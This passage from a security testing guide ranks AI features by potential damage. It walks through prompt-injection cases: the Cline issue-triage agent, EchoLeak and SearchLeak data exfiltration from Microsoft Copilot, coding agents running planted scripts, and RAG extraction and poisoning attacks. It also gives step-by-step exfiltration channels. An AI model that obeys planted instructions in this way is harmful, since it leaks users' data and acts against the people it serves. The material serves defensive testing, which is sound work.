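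On 450 records of indirect injection, the best method based only on the tool scored 0.380, and one that also used the request and its context scored 0.439. A perfect ordering would score 1, and a random one could score up to about 0.36 because 164 of the records were labeled "block". Tool descriptions alone were a poor guide to which calls were dangerous, and context helped only somewhat. The labels came partly from the researchers' own formula, so the scores don't measure real damage. Capability is still the right basis for ranking features, because blast radius covers the worst call an attacker could cause.

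### Excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy

OWASP traces excessive agency to three causes, and each appears in a different part of the feature record.

| Cause | OWASP's example | Where it shows in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive functionality | An agent needs to read documents, but the ready-made tool can also change and delete them | The tool list contains functions that the task doesn't use |
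| Excessive permissions | A tool that reads one user's files connects through an account that can open everyone's | The credential allows more than the tool list suggests |
| Excessive autonomy | A tool deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation | A high-impact action takes effect before anyone sees it |

Excessive functionality often arises when a team tries a plugin during development, switches to a better one and forgets to remove the old one, so the model can still call it. Comparing the tool list in the running version with the owner's description of the task will usually reveal the leftover plugin.

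Excessive permissions are harder to notice because the tool may still work correctly. OWASP describes a tool meant to read a database, but its account can also insert, update and delete data. As with Drift's Salesforce token, an attacker could use the extra rights through an injection only if the model can write its own queries.

For the mailbox assistant, OWASP offers one remedy for each cause: a tool that can only read mail, a login that permits only reading, or a rule that the user must press "send" herself. The read-only login is the strongest, because the mail server rejects any attempt by the model to send mail. A read-only tool is nearly as good, provided the agent has no shell or other open-ended tool that could get around the restriction. The rule about pressing "send" works only if someone reads the message first, and approval prompts have their own weaknesses.

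An agent can have a large blast radius without any excess. For example, a tool that pays suppliers must be able to send money. The three causes are therefore most useful for finding potential damage that the team can remove before testing. If the assistant never needed to send mail, removing that function takes less work than testing whether someone can abuse it. The ranking should then be based on the damage that is still possible.

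### NetInjectBench: blocking the write tool

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against ranking agents by their most powerful write tool. It contains 130 scenarios in which an agent helps to run a computer network. An operator gives the agent a legitimate task, such as investigating lost data packets, together with a ticket, log or chat message that may contain an attacker's instructions. The agent then chooses one tool.

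It has six mock tools. Three read routine information, and one opens an incident ticket. The other two are more dangerous. `query_topology` reveals the network's internal structure, and `apply_config_change` changes its settings.

Forty scenarios contain no attack. Another 40 contain weak attacks, which openly tell the agent to ignore policy, and 40 contain strong attacks, which use false claims of, for example, a manager's approval or an emergency. In the last ten, the change is legitimate and the agent should make it, so a defence that blocks everything can't get a perfect score. Shayoni and colleagues ran the scenarios on three small open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which gave 240 runs with attacks. The table shows the share of those runs that ended in an unsafe action.

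| Defence | Weak attacks | Strong attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.50% | 97.50% | 82.50% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 13.45% | 37.82% | 25.63% |
| The same instructions, repeated after the untrusted text | 10.83% | 32.50% | 21.67% |
| Spotlighting, which marks the untrusted text | 8.33% | 28.33% | 18.33% |
| A second model call that judges the proposed action | 5.00% | 15.00% | 10.00% |
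| Blocking the configuration tool | 5.00% | 5.00% | 5.00% |
| Checking a separate approval record | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Blocking the configuration tool looks like a weaker defence when the results are split by type of harm than it does in the last column, where it looks good and the remaining risk looks small.

| Type of harm | No defence | Safety instructions | Configuration tool blocked | Approval check |
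|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe change to an access list | 83.33% | 23.33% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsafe configuration change | 80.00% | 25.00% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsafe routing change | 77.78% | 14.29% | 0% | 0% |
| Exposure of sensitive information | 100% | 91.67% | 100% | 0% |

Blocking the tool stopped every unsafe change to access lists, the rules about who and what may connect to a network. But attacks that asked for the network map succeeded as often as they did without any defence. They account for all 12 of the successful attacks in 240 runs, an overall success rate of 5%. That average understates the weakness because the benchmark contained few attacks aimed at reading information.

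The twelve runs cover only four scenarios, each run on all three models, so the 100% figure is a weak estimate of how often a model would obey such a request. The rate also depends on the model. With safety instructions in the prompt, Qwen still took an unsafe action in 63.75% of attack runs and Llama in 3.75%, and many products now use much stronger models than either. The main finding doesn't depend on a precise rate, because a rule that blocks one write tool doesn't block a read tool, whichever model calls it.

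The benchmark also counts the query itself as the unsafe action. It doesn't test whether the network map then reaches the attacker, which depends on the agent's other tools and on who sees its output. So the result doesn't prove that a sensitive read is as damaging as a configuration change. It does show that a ranking based only on write tools would put an agent with `query_topology` and no configuration tool at the bottom, even though that agent could reveal a map of the network.

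Blocking the configuration tool also stopped all 30 runs in which the change was legitimate. The approval check allowed all 30, because it looked up whether a separate system had approved that change, on that device, at that time. In a further test, it rejected all 90 requests with wrong or missing approval details. Shayoni and colleagues assume that an attacker can't alter the approval records. Under that assumption, zero successful attacks is close to guaranteed, since none of the attacks had a valid approval. Such a check is worth recording in a ranking as a limit on what an injection can do. Testers should then focus on finding out who can write to the approval system.

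### Two assessments of coding agents

Coding agents combine several of the effects in the first table because they read and edit files, run commands and often hold a developer's credentials. In *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) tested seven applications in November 2025, most of them coding tools. All seven could connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. In each test, the researchers connected a tool whose description contained hidden instructions, then made an ordinary request, such as adding two numbers. They tried four attacks: reading sensitive files, recording the user's activity, creating a deceptive link, and downloading and running a script.

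The code editor Cursor was vulnerable to all four attacks. It asked for the user's approval before reading files but did not warn of the risk. Cursor and Cline, another coding assistant, ran remote scripts. In four other applications, the model refused to run them. The seventh, Langflow, tried to download the script but had no way to run it.

Only a limit like Langflow's should lower the estimate of damage, because it came from a missing capability and would have held even if the model had obeyed completely. A model's refusal is weaker protection because an injection can get past it. Huang and colleagues criticise the reliance on model behaviour instead of sandboxes and network controls.

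An earlier study, *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2025), suggests how fragile refusals can be. The researchers adapted their attack to each of six products (Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot, Windsurf, Cline and Trae) and got every combination of agent and model they tested to run their code. Claude Code was among the products that refused the simpler script attack in Huang and colleagues' tests, but the two studies used different versions and methods, so their results don't contradict each other. An adapted attack can succeed where a fixed one fails, as it did against the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke.

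Both studies begin after the victim has connected a malicious tool. They don't measure how often that happens, so they provide little evidence about likelihood. They are more informative about damage, and they suggest that the brand of coding agent is a poor basis for ranking. A successful attack on an agent in an isolated container with a copy of one project can do less damage than an attack on the same product running on a laptop that holds the keys to the company's servers.

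### The Cline incident

In early 2026, an attacker apparently used a small agent at Cline, which makes a coding assistant, to gain a way to publish software under the company's name. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) is Cline's own account. In December 2025, Cline had added the agent to sort issues (bug reports and requests) on its GitHub page. The agent started whenever somebody opened an issue, and it could run shell commands. Since anyone can create a GitHub account, the agent's exposure was level 4.

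The agent's permissions looked modest. It could read the code but not change it, it could write to issues, and it ran on a temporary machine. But GitHub let it share a cache (files kept to speed up later jobs) with the nightly job that published new versions of Cline. An attacker who ran code through the agent could plant files in that cache. The publishing job would then load them and run the attacker's code with access to Cline's publishing credentials.

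The security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness and reported it on 1 January. Cline did not act until he made it public on 9 February. Cline then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began to replace the credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, a registry from which developers install software. On 17 February, someone used the token that still worked to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. The altered version was available for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of 4,000 downloads.

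Somebody had attacked the agent well before Khan went public. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) recovered a deleted issue from 28 January whose title contained instructions for the agent. Whoever opened the issue closed it about five minutes later. Bargury concludes that an unknown person found Khan's publicly visible test copy of the project and used Khan's method on the real project to steal the credentials. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* cautions that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the thief got the token. The injection is the most likely route, but the evidence that it led to the theft is circumstantial.

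The attacker's access was limited throughout because the agent's job had no permission to change Cline's source code, and Cline's plugin for JetBrains editors had its own project and credentials. Cline also replaced the tokens for its Visual Studio Code extension on 9 February, and its audit found no unauthorised versions of the extension. But if the attacker stole those tokens on 28 January, they had 12 days to use them. Khan (2026) writes in *Clinejection* that the nightly credentials had the same access as the production ones, and that an attacker could have used them to send malware to millions of developers.

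OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Rizwan describes the effect on users as low. Bargury objects to the low severity rating in Cline's advisory. They are judging different things. The actual damage was small because the attacker chose a harmless addition, and a ranking shouldn't rely on that choice. The possible damage included the effects of anything the attacker could have published with the same token.

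A tester who recorded only the agent's own permissions would have ranked it near the bottom. The clue that it belonged higher was in the output field. Besides listing the places an agent can write to, a tester has to check which other programs read from those places and what credentials those programs hold.

### Are read-only agents safe?

Many teams don't test read-only agents, and they have a good reason. An agent that truly can't write data, spend money or run code can't delete a database or pay a false invoice. If it also reads only public information, or shows its answers only to people already allowed to see everything it reads, the worst outcome is usually a misleading answer.

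A read-only agent could still do serious harm by disclosing data, for example if it reads salary records and answers questions from all staff. The "read-only" label is also often wrong. The Cline agent had read-only access to the code but also had a shell. In OWASP's example, a tool meant for reading a database logs in with an account that can delete from it.

An agent labeled read-only deserves a low rank only if the tester has confirmed that the label is accurate, and the data the agent can read either is harmless or can't reach anyone who shouldn't see it.

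### Does every agent belong at the top?

Others would rank every agent first because agents choose their own steps and their tools combine in ways that are easy to miss. The Cline incident supports this caution. Assuming the worst about blank fields already keeps an agent near the top of the ranking until someone lists its tools.

Putting every agent first doesn't work as a permanent rule, because it gives no order for testing 20 agents and ranks some of them too high. An agent that checks whether meeting rooms are free and books one can cause some annoyance, but a manager can undo the bookings. A search tool that can't take actions but can read every employee's medical file could do far more damage. An agent is a model that chooses which tools to use, and the damage depends on which tools it has.

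### Questions that separate high-damage agents from low-damage ones

The tester can put these questions to the feature record in order. The early ones can settle a high rank by themselves.

1. **Can the model write code, shell commands or free-form queries that a tool then runs?** If so, the tester should grade the agent by everything its machine and credentials can reach.
2. **Can it give anyone new access, or create an account or key?** An attacker could use that access after the team has switched the agent off.
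3. **What is the most sensitive thing it can read, and can any of its output reach someone who shouldn't see it?** Two harmless answers here remove most of the risk of a leak.
4. **What is the worst action that nobody could undo?** The answer should include a size, such as one order, one customer's records or all payments this month.
5. **How often could it repeat that action before someone stopped it?** If nobody monitors the agent, the answer is the number of times it could act before a customer complained.
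6. **Which other programs or agents act on what it writes?** The tester should follow the data to the next set of credentials, as an attacker would.
7. **Which limits would hold if the model did everything the attacker asked?** A read-only login or a separate approval record may count. An instruction in the system prompt doesn't.

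## Features that handle a signed-in user's data

Many AI features read live account data. A shop's assistant looks up orders, and a workplace assistant searches its user's mail and files. Each may have only one tool, which reads records, so grading the tools would rank the two assistants equally. To tell such features apart, a tester has to find out whose records the tool can return, which identity it uses to request them, and how the data could reach someone who shouldn't have it.

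### The user's own token or a shared account

Suppose an online shop has 200,000 customers and an assistant that answers questions about orders. Its developers could have the assistant send the customer's sign-in token to the account system with every call. The account system then checks the token and returns only that customer's orders. If an attacker manipulates the model into requesting another customer's orders, the account system rejects the request.

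Alternatively, the developers could give the assistant a service account that can read every customer's orders, let the model fill in the customer number, and use the system prompt to instruct it to discuss only the signed-in customer. The account system can't enforce that instruction, because every call comes from the same service account. An attacker who gets the model to ignore the instruction can look up one customer after another. At 100 look-ups a minute, copying all 200,000 records would take about 33 hours.

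Retries make the difference larger. Suppose an attacker signs in as a customer and makes 100 independent injection attempts, each with a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. One success exposes all 200,000 records if the feature uses the shared account, but only the attacker's own if it uses each customer's token.

OWASP recommends running each tool in the context of the individual user and having the connected system, rather than the model, decide what to allow. Some older account systems can't accept customers' tokens. A service account can still keep customers' data separate if ordinary software takes the customer number from the login session and adds it to each call, so that the model never chooses it. The protection then depends on that code working correctly.

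| How the feature reaches account data | Attacker types into the feature | Attacker plants text that a victim's session reads |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own token | The attacker's own data | That victim's data |
| A shared account, with the customer number set by software | The attacker's own data | That victim's data |
| A shared account, with only the prompt to keep users apart | Everybody's data | Everybody's data, if it has a way out |

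In normal use, all three designs show people only their own orders, so the owner may truthfully say that the assistant does this, whichever design it uses. To identify the design, the tester can ask the same question from two test accounts and check the account system's log. If both calls appear under the same name, the feature uses a shared account. The tester should then read the tool definition to see whether the model supplies the customer number and, if it does, call the tool directly from the first account's session with the second account's number.

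### The confused deputy

Security engineers call this weakness the confused-deputy problem. A confused deputy is a program that has more authority than its user, who can get it to misuse that authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, which sold time on its computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. When a user named the billing file for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote it.

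The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write. Nothing in the request specified whose authority should apply. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. Passing on a customer's token is similar, because the request then carries the customer's authority instead of the assistant's.

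David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but that a language model is "inherently confusable". He advises them to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. For the shop's assistant with a shared account, that means assuming a stranger could search every order.

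He also suggests logging failed tool calls, since attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. If the tool calls use customers' own tokens, someone trying other people's numbers produces a string of refusals that staff can notice in the logs, but if they use the shared account, the same calls succeed and look like ordinary use.

Restricting an assistant to the user's own token doesn't solve the whole problem, because a stranger can still use an email to direct an employee's mailbox assistant to act with her token. David C relays a simple rule that when a model reads text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no access to the employee's other mail. The rule is sound, but it makes such assistants much less useful, because people use them largely to combine what outsiders send them with what they already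 have.

### Own data, one victim's data, many people's data

Reports that an assistant "leaked account data" can describe very different amounts of damage. If a customer gets the assistant to print her own address and order history, she has learned nothing that her account page doesn't already show. That is usually a minor finding, but there are exceptions:

- The record contains things the company keeps from the customer, such as a fraud score, staff notes or the fact that someone is investigating her.
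- It contains other people's details. A joint account may hold the new address of a partner who has moved out.
- The account page hides part of a value, such as a card number, in case somebody else picks up an unlocked phone, but the assistant gives it in full.
- The user is an employee. "Her own data" then means everything she can open, which may include a salary file that someone shared too widely.

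An attack that reaches one victim's data is more serious, and how serious depends on what that victim can access. A shop customer's token gives access to one order history, while a finance director's gives access to much of the company's data. Testers should grade a workplace assistant by the damage an attacker could do through the user with the widest access.

An attack can reach many people through a shared account with access to everyone's data, or because the attacker can easily repeat an attack that affects one person at a time. For example, an attacker can send an email that works on one employee to 5,000 of them, and if it works on 2%, the attack has 100 victims. It therefore helps to record, for each feature, how many accounts one successful attack opens and how much effort another attempt takes.

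### The ways out

An attacker who signs in and asks for someone else's record can read the answer on the screen, but one who plants text in a victim's email can't see the victim's screen and needs another way to get the data out.

Testing the channels requires two test accounts, an outside mailbox and a web server whose log the tester can read. The second account's record should contain a marker, an invented string that appears nowhere else.

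| Channel | How data leaves | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The reply | The attacker is the user and reads the answer | From the first account, request the second account's record, then check what the tool returned as well as what the model wrote |
| A link | The user clicks an address that contains the data | Ask for a link to the test server with the marker in it, click it and read the server's log |
| An image, font or style sheet | The browser loads it without a click | Ask for one from the test server and watch the log while the answer is still appearing |
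| An outgoing message | The feature sends an email or calendar invitation | Ask it to send the marker to the outside mailbox |
| A tool call | The feature opens a web address that contains the data | Ask it to open an address on the test server and read the log there |
| Stored memory | The feature saves data or an instruction and uses it later | Plant a harmless instruction in a test document, then look for its effect in a new conversation and from the second account |

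Except for the memory test, these tests use plain requests without any injection, because they check whether the channel exists. If the model refuses to write the link, the developers can replace its reply with a fixed one that contains the link. If the marker then reaches the server, the channel is open, however well the model behaves. A channel counts as closed only if something other than the model blocks it.

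Links and images have been a security problem for years. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), a researcher found in February 2024 that a phishing email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, search the victim's inbox and hide what it found in a clickable link. Microsoft fixed this in July 2024. Amazon addressed a similar weakness in its Q for Business assistant by no longer displaying links.

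A feature that removes images can still leak data through other things a web page loads. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes a preview feature in Copilot that removed image tags but still loaded fonts from outside servers. A malicious Word document could make Copilot find an email and put its text into the address of a font. The write-up also reports that the list of permitted sites differed between the web pages that hosted Copilot, so a tester should repeat the test in every application where the feature appears.

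Tool calls may leave no trace on the user's computer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a weakness in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email could make the agent put inbox data in a web address and request it from an attacker's server. The request came from the provider's servers, so monitoring the browser or the machines of the user's company could miss it. The test therefore relies on the receiving server's log. The provider fixed the weakness in August 2025.

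Some providers let a model automatically open or display a web address only if the address is already in a public search index. An unindexed test server would therefore receive nothing, and the channel would look closed. Embrace The Red describes the measure as worthwhile but notes that small amounts of data can still get through, so "narrow" is a better entry than "closed".

Memory can turn one successful attack into a lasting leak. In the same research, Copilot saved an instruction from an uploaded document after the user asked for a summary and answered a harmless-looking follow-up question. In later conversations, Copilot sent out passwords the user mentioned. Microsoft had fixed the memory attack by December 2025 and the font route by March 2026. Microsoft's documentation stated in April 2026 that changes to memory produced no audit log entries, so a tester has to read the list of saved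 memories.

### EchoLeak: from an email to a possible leak

EchoLeak is the best-documented attack of this kind on a widely used product. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the company Aim Security, found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025 and reported it privately. Its entry in the public catalogue of software flaws is CVE-2025-32711. Copilot worked with the permissions of the employee using it, so it could read her mailbox, files and Teams chats. Outsiders couldn't use it, but they could send her an email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes the sequence:

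1. **The email arrives.** Its instructions address the human recipient and never mention AI, so Microsoft's filter for injections doesn't recognise them. The email is long and repeats the instructions under headings about everyday topics, such as leave and onboarding.
2. **The employee asks Copilot a work question.** Copilot searches her data for relevant material. Because the email covers so many topics, part of it matches, and the software adds it to the model's input together with genuine documents.
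3. **The model follows the instructions.** It picks out the most sensitive item in its input and writes it into a web address on the attacker's server, as the source of an image. Copilot normally removes outside links and images, but the filter misses one way of writing them.
4. **Her browser tries to load the image.** The page has a list of sites from which it may load images, and the attacker's server isn't on it. A Microsoft Teams service is, however, and that service fetches other addresses on request.
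5. **The Teams service contacts the attacker's server.** The attacker reads the data in the server's log. The email also told its "recipient" never to refer to it, so Copilot's answer doesn't reveal where the instructions came from.

The researchers called the attack zero-click because the employee didn't have to open the email or click anything. She did have to ask Copilot something that brought up the email. Ravia reports that the repeated headings made Copilot bring it up for various topics, but doesn't say how often.

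The demonstration showed that anything in the model's input could leave the company, including the chat history and any document Copilot had fetched for the question. An attacker would have received only what was in the input alongside the email, not a whole mailbox at once, though further questions might have exposed more.

Microsoft began fixing the flaw in April 2025 and finished in May. It made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw was made public on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that Microsoft said there was no evidence of exploitation and told Aim Labs that no customers were affected. Outsiders can't check that, but Microsoft was probably well placed to do so because the data would have passed through its own Teams service. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its type, meaning that it worked on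 a product in use, not that anybody lost data.

Ravia coined the term "LLM scope violation" for outside text that makes a model use trusted internal data. The developer Simon Willison doubted that the pattern was new or needed a name. For ranking, the older term "confused deputy" fits well enough, since Copilot acted with the employee's authority.

### SearchLeak and the routes that reopened

A year later, the security company Varonis got data out of the same product by another route (*SearchLeak*, 2026). The attack began with a link to a genuine Microsoft address that contained a search request. When the victim clicked it, Copilot treated the request as instructions and searched her mailbox. Its answer included an image, which the browser tried to load while the text was still appearing. Copilot's software neutralised images only once the answer was complete. The image's address pointed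 to Microsoft's search engine Bing, which was on the permitted list and fetched the attacker's address itself.

The demonstration stole only the subject line of an email, but subject lines often contain one-time security codes, which an attacker may be able to use to get into another account. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates the flaw critical, records no exploitation and states that the company has fully mitigated it.

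EchoLeak and SearchLeak both sent data out through a trusted Microsoft service that would fetch any address. Varonis advises security teams to review their lists of permitted sites for such services. A tester can do this before trying any injection by checking which listed sites fetch addresses that a user supplies.

Microsoft closed each of these routes, and researchers found new ones. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of incidents, lists another leak through a crafted link, which Microsoft patched in August. Researchers study Copilot heavily, so the number of findings isn't evidence that it is less secure than its rivals. The known ways to get data out changed every few months, but an assistant with an employee's permissions could still read much the same data. A patch for one channel is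 therefore a weak reason to lower a feature's rank, and removing access to the data or blocking all outside addresses is a better one.

### When the attacker changes the account

Attackers can also do harm by using account features to change a user's data. The user may lose one parcel if an attacker changes the delivery address, or a month's pay if the attacker changes the bank account. Changing the email address or phone number used for account recovery can be worse than either, because whoever controls the new one can reset the password, lock out the owner, and then read and change everything else.

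Attackers did this on Instagram in spring 2026. Meta had introduced an AI support assistant to help people locked out of their accounts. According to Krebs on Security (2026), a video circulating on Telegram appeared to show an attacker connecting from near the target's usual location, starting a password reset and asking the assistant to link a new email address to the account. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the attacker used it to set a new password. Intruders defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force, and claimed to have taken short account names with a high resale value.

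Meta reported 20,225 potentially affected people, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse*. That is an upper limit, because some of the resets may have come from the accounts' real owners. OODA Loop's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached* cites Meta's filing, which says the breach began on 17 April and Meta discovered it on 31 May. Each request opened only one account, but attackers could make another with almost no effort, and Meta took six weeks to notice.

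Press reports said that hackers had tricked the chatbot, but Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, states that the tool worked as intended and that, because of a bug, separate code did not check whether the new address belonged to the account. Both descriptions can be true. The attackers made a plain request, the assistant passed it on, and the software behind it used Meta's authority to act for someone who had not proved that the account was theirs. This makes the attack a confused deputy problem, but probably not a prompt injection. A team that tested the assistant only for injection could have missed the bug.

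Account recovery is especially risky because the person asking can't sign in. The feature has no user token to pass on, so it must act with the company's own authority, and anyone can start a conversation with it. The feature belongs near the top of the ranking, even if it never displays personal data, unless a separate check limits what it can change.

The attackers said that their method failed on accounts with multi-factor authentication, a check outside the assistant that requires further proof of identity besides the password. Testers can look for similar protection by using the first test account to request a new email address, phone number or password for the second. They should note whether the system demands proof that the assistant can't waive, whether it sends a warning to the old address, and how long it waits before making the change. A warning gives the owner a chance to stop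 the takeover only if it arrives before the change takes effect, for example two days before.

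## Retrieval systems that hold regulated documents

An assistant that answers from patient letters, contracts or staff policies usually uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When a user asks a question, the software searches a copy of the documents made earlier and adds the relevant material it finds to the model's input. The copy may lack the permissions of the originals, whereas a shop's account system can check a customer's permission every time an assistant requests an order.

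Mistakes do more damage when the documents contain regulated data, such as health, payment or personal records, whose disclosure or alteration carries legal duties.

### Where extraction and poisoning enter the pipeline

A typical system has six steps:

1. **Ingestion.** A program collects documents from their sources and copies the text.
2. **Splitting.** It cuts each document into short passages, called chunks.
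3. **Embedding.** An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The vectors and their text go into an index.
4. **Search.** The software turns the user's question into a vector too and finds the chunks with the most similar vectors. Some systems add a reranker, a second model that compares the question with each of these chunks and keeps the best.
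5. **Permission filter.** The software removes chunks that this user may not read. Some systems lack this step.
6. **Answer.** The model receives the question and the remaining chunks and writes a reply.

Extraction starts at step 4, when someone asks questions that retrieve documents they aren't allowed to see, and it works if the permission filter is missing or wrong. Poisoning starts at step 1, when someone plants a document that contains a false fact or instructions for the model. The document takes effect at step 6, for every later reader whose question retrieves it. The attacker doesn't need direct access to the document store. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) lists product reviews and support tickets as possible ways to plant such a document.

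A correct permission filter prevents extraction but not poisoning, because readers are normally entitled to see the planted document. In the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot, for example, the employee was allowed to read the email that carried the instructions. To limit poisoning, an organisation has to control who can add or edit files.

### How a copy loses its access rules

Suppose a hospital keeps its letters in folders that only the treating department can open. The ingestion program logs in with a service account that can open all of them, and writes the text into one index. The list of who may open each folder stays in the document store. Unless the program also copies that list, the search ignores who may read each chunk, and a receptionist's innocent question can bring up a psychiatric letter.

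*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whoever runs such a system becomes responsible for documents that other people wrote for other purposes. They may have written frankly because they knew who could open the folder.

Even if the program copies the access list, the filter can still go wrong:

- A nurse changes department and loses access to a folder, but the index keeps the old list until its next update.
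- A program summarises several letters in one chunk. Only people who may read all of those letters should see the summary.
- Some indexes store facts as a graph, with links between patients, drugs and documents, and the search can follow a link from a permitted entry to a forbidden one. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists a method that checks permission at every link.
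- The original folder was open to too many people. The filter then works correctly and still discloses the letters.

According to *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026), a search must return only vectors that the role making the request may read. A separate index for each role needs no filter, but a chunk that 20 roles share is stored 20 times. Filtering after the search saves space but can remove every result, leaving nothing to answer from. If a user may read 2% of the chunks, the search returns ten, and permission is unrelated to relevance, the chance that the user may read at least one of them is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. Developers under pressure to improve the answers may be tempted to loosen the filter.

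Either design protects the documents if the software removes forbidden chunks before the model receives them. As with the shop's assistant, an instruction in the system prompt is no substitute for this filtering.

The index also needs protection from people who access it directly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that early releases of several vector databases had no authentication, and cites 2023 research that recovered most of a text from its vector. The feature's record should therefore list a backup that contains only vectors as a copy of the documents.

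### Testing with two accounts and a marked document

A tester can check the filter without any injection, using two test accounts and one invented document.

1. Write a short document about a made-up subject, such as the staffing of a clinic that doesn't exist, and include a marker.
2. Put it in a folder that the first account can open and the second can't. Confirm this in the document store itself.
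3. After the next ingestion, ask about the clinic from the first account. If the marker doesn't appear, the document isn't in the index or the search can't find it, and the rest of the test would prove nothing.
4. Ask the same question from the second account, then ask whether any document about the clinic exists. Check the answer, the list of sources and the log of retrieved chunks.
5. Remove the first account's access and repeat the question every hour until the marker disappears. The delay shows how long a former employee or a transferred nurse can keep reading.
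6. Delete the document and ask again, since a deleted file may survive in the index.

The log matters in the fourth step because the model can refuse a question even when the filter has failed. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes tests on AnythingLLM, a program for building such systems, in which the search still returned chunks that users could see when the model rejected the question. Even if a product hides the chunks, their presence in the log means that the model received text it shouldn't have, and a cleverer question might get the model to reveal it.

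To test for poisoning, the tester can plant a document using the least trusted account that can add one. It should contain a harmless false fact, such as an opening time for an invented clinic, and the tester should ask about that fact from another account in several wordings. A second document can contain a harmless instruction, such as to end the answer with a particular word. Both documents should go in a test copy of the index if there is one. Otherwise, the tester has to delete them afterwards and confirm that they are gone.

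### Extraction experiments

Researchers have mostly studied extraction from systems without a permission filter. In *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026) ran six attacks against four defences. They used four document collections: medical questions and answers, company emails from Enron, Harry Potter text and Pokémon facts. In five of the attacks, each question contained both text to steer the search and a command to repeat whatever it found. The sixth, IKEA, used ordinary-sounding questions.

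One of their measures divides the number of different records retrieved by the total number retrieved, including repeats. It shows how efficiently an attack explores the index, not how much of the index it obtains. The table gives the averages for three of the attacks.

| Attack | How it chooses questions | No defence | With a minimum similarity | Needs the system's embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
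| DGEA | Builds strings whose vectors lie far from earlier finds | 60.9% | 24.0% | Yes, to work well |
| CopyBreak | Explores new topics, then text next to earlier finds | 26.5% | 22.4% | No |
| IKEA | Asks natural questions on changing topics | 24.5% | 31.3% | No |

DGEA looks the most dangerous, but it relies on access that many attackers lack. When the attacker's embedding model differed from the system's, its results fell sharply. CopyBreak and IKEA did about as well with either model, so they are better guides to what an ordinary user could do. (IKEA's figure probably rose under the defence because the filter removed repeats and weak matches, which left a larger share of new records.)

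As a rough estimate, if each question retrieves three records and 24.5% of all retrieved records are new, an attacker sees 500 different records after about 680 questions. A script asking one question every ten seconds would finish in under two hours. A real attack would probably take longer, because new records become harder to find and the model also has to reveal the records it receives.

The defences all had gaps. A model that screened questions for signs of extraction blocked most of the attacks but not IKEA. Requiring a similarity of 0.5 or more brought retrieval close to zero for nearly every attack but also made the search miss documents that honest users needed. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) cites earlier work in which reranking made almost no difference and summarising the retrieved text halved extraction success, which would still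 leave a serious breach if the documents were medical records.

None of the four defences that Qi and colleagues tested checks who is asking. Their results therefore apply to an index with no permission filter. If a feature has a working filter, the same attacks retrieve only documents the attacker could already open, so the two-account test is a better basis for ranking the feature than any of these percentages.

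### Poisoning experiments

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) started this line of research with *PoisonedRAG*. They chose 100 factual questions and a wrong answer for each, then planted five texts per question in a collection of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. The system gave that wrong answer 97% of the time.

A planted text works only if the search retrieves it and the model bases its answer on it. Zou and colleagues began their text with a copy of the target question, so that the search would retrieve it, and then added a short false passage, written by a language model, to produce the wrong answer. The attacker couldn't query the system or read its documents.

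In the same study, planting an instruction to give the wrong answer worked 62% of the time, less often than planting false facts. This matters for defence because a filter that looks for commands would miss a passage that only states a wrong dose.

The 97% figure comes from a test in which the system passed five texts to the model and the attacker had planted five, so the false passages usually filled nearly the whole input. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among the search results. Copying the question into the planted texts also makes them easy to filter out, according to *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

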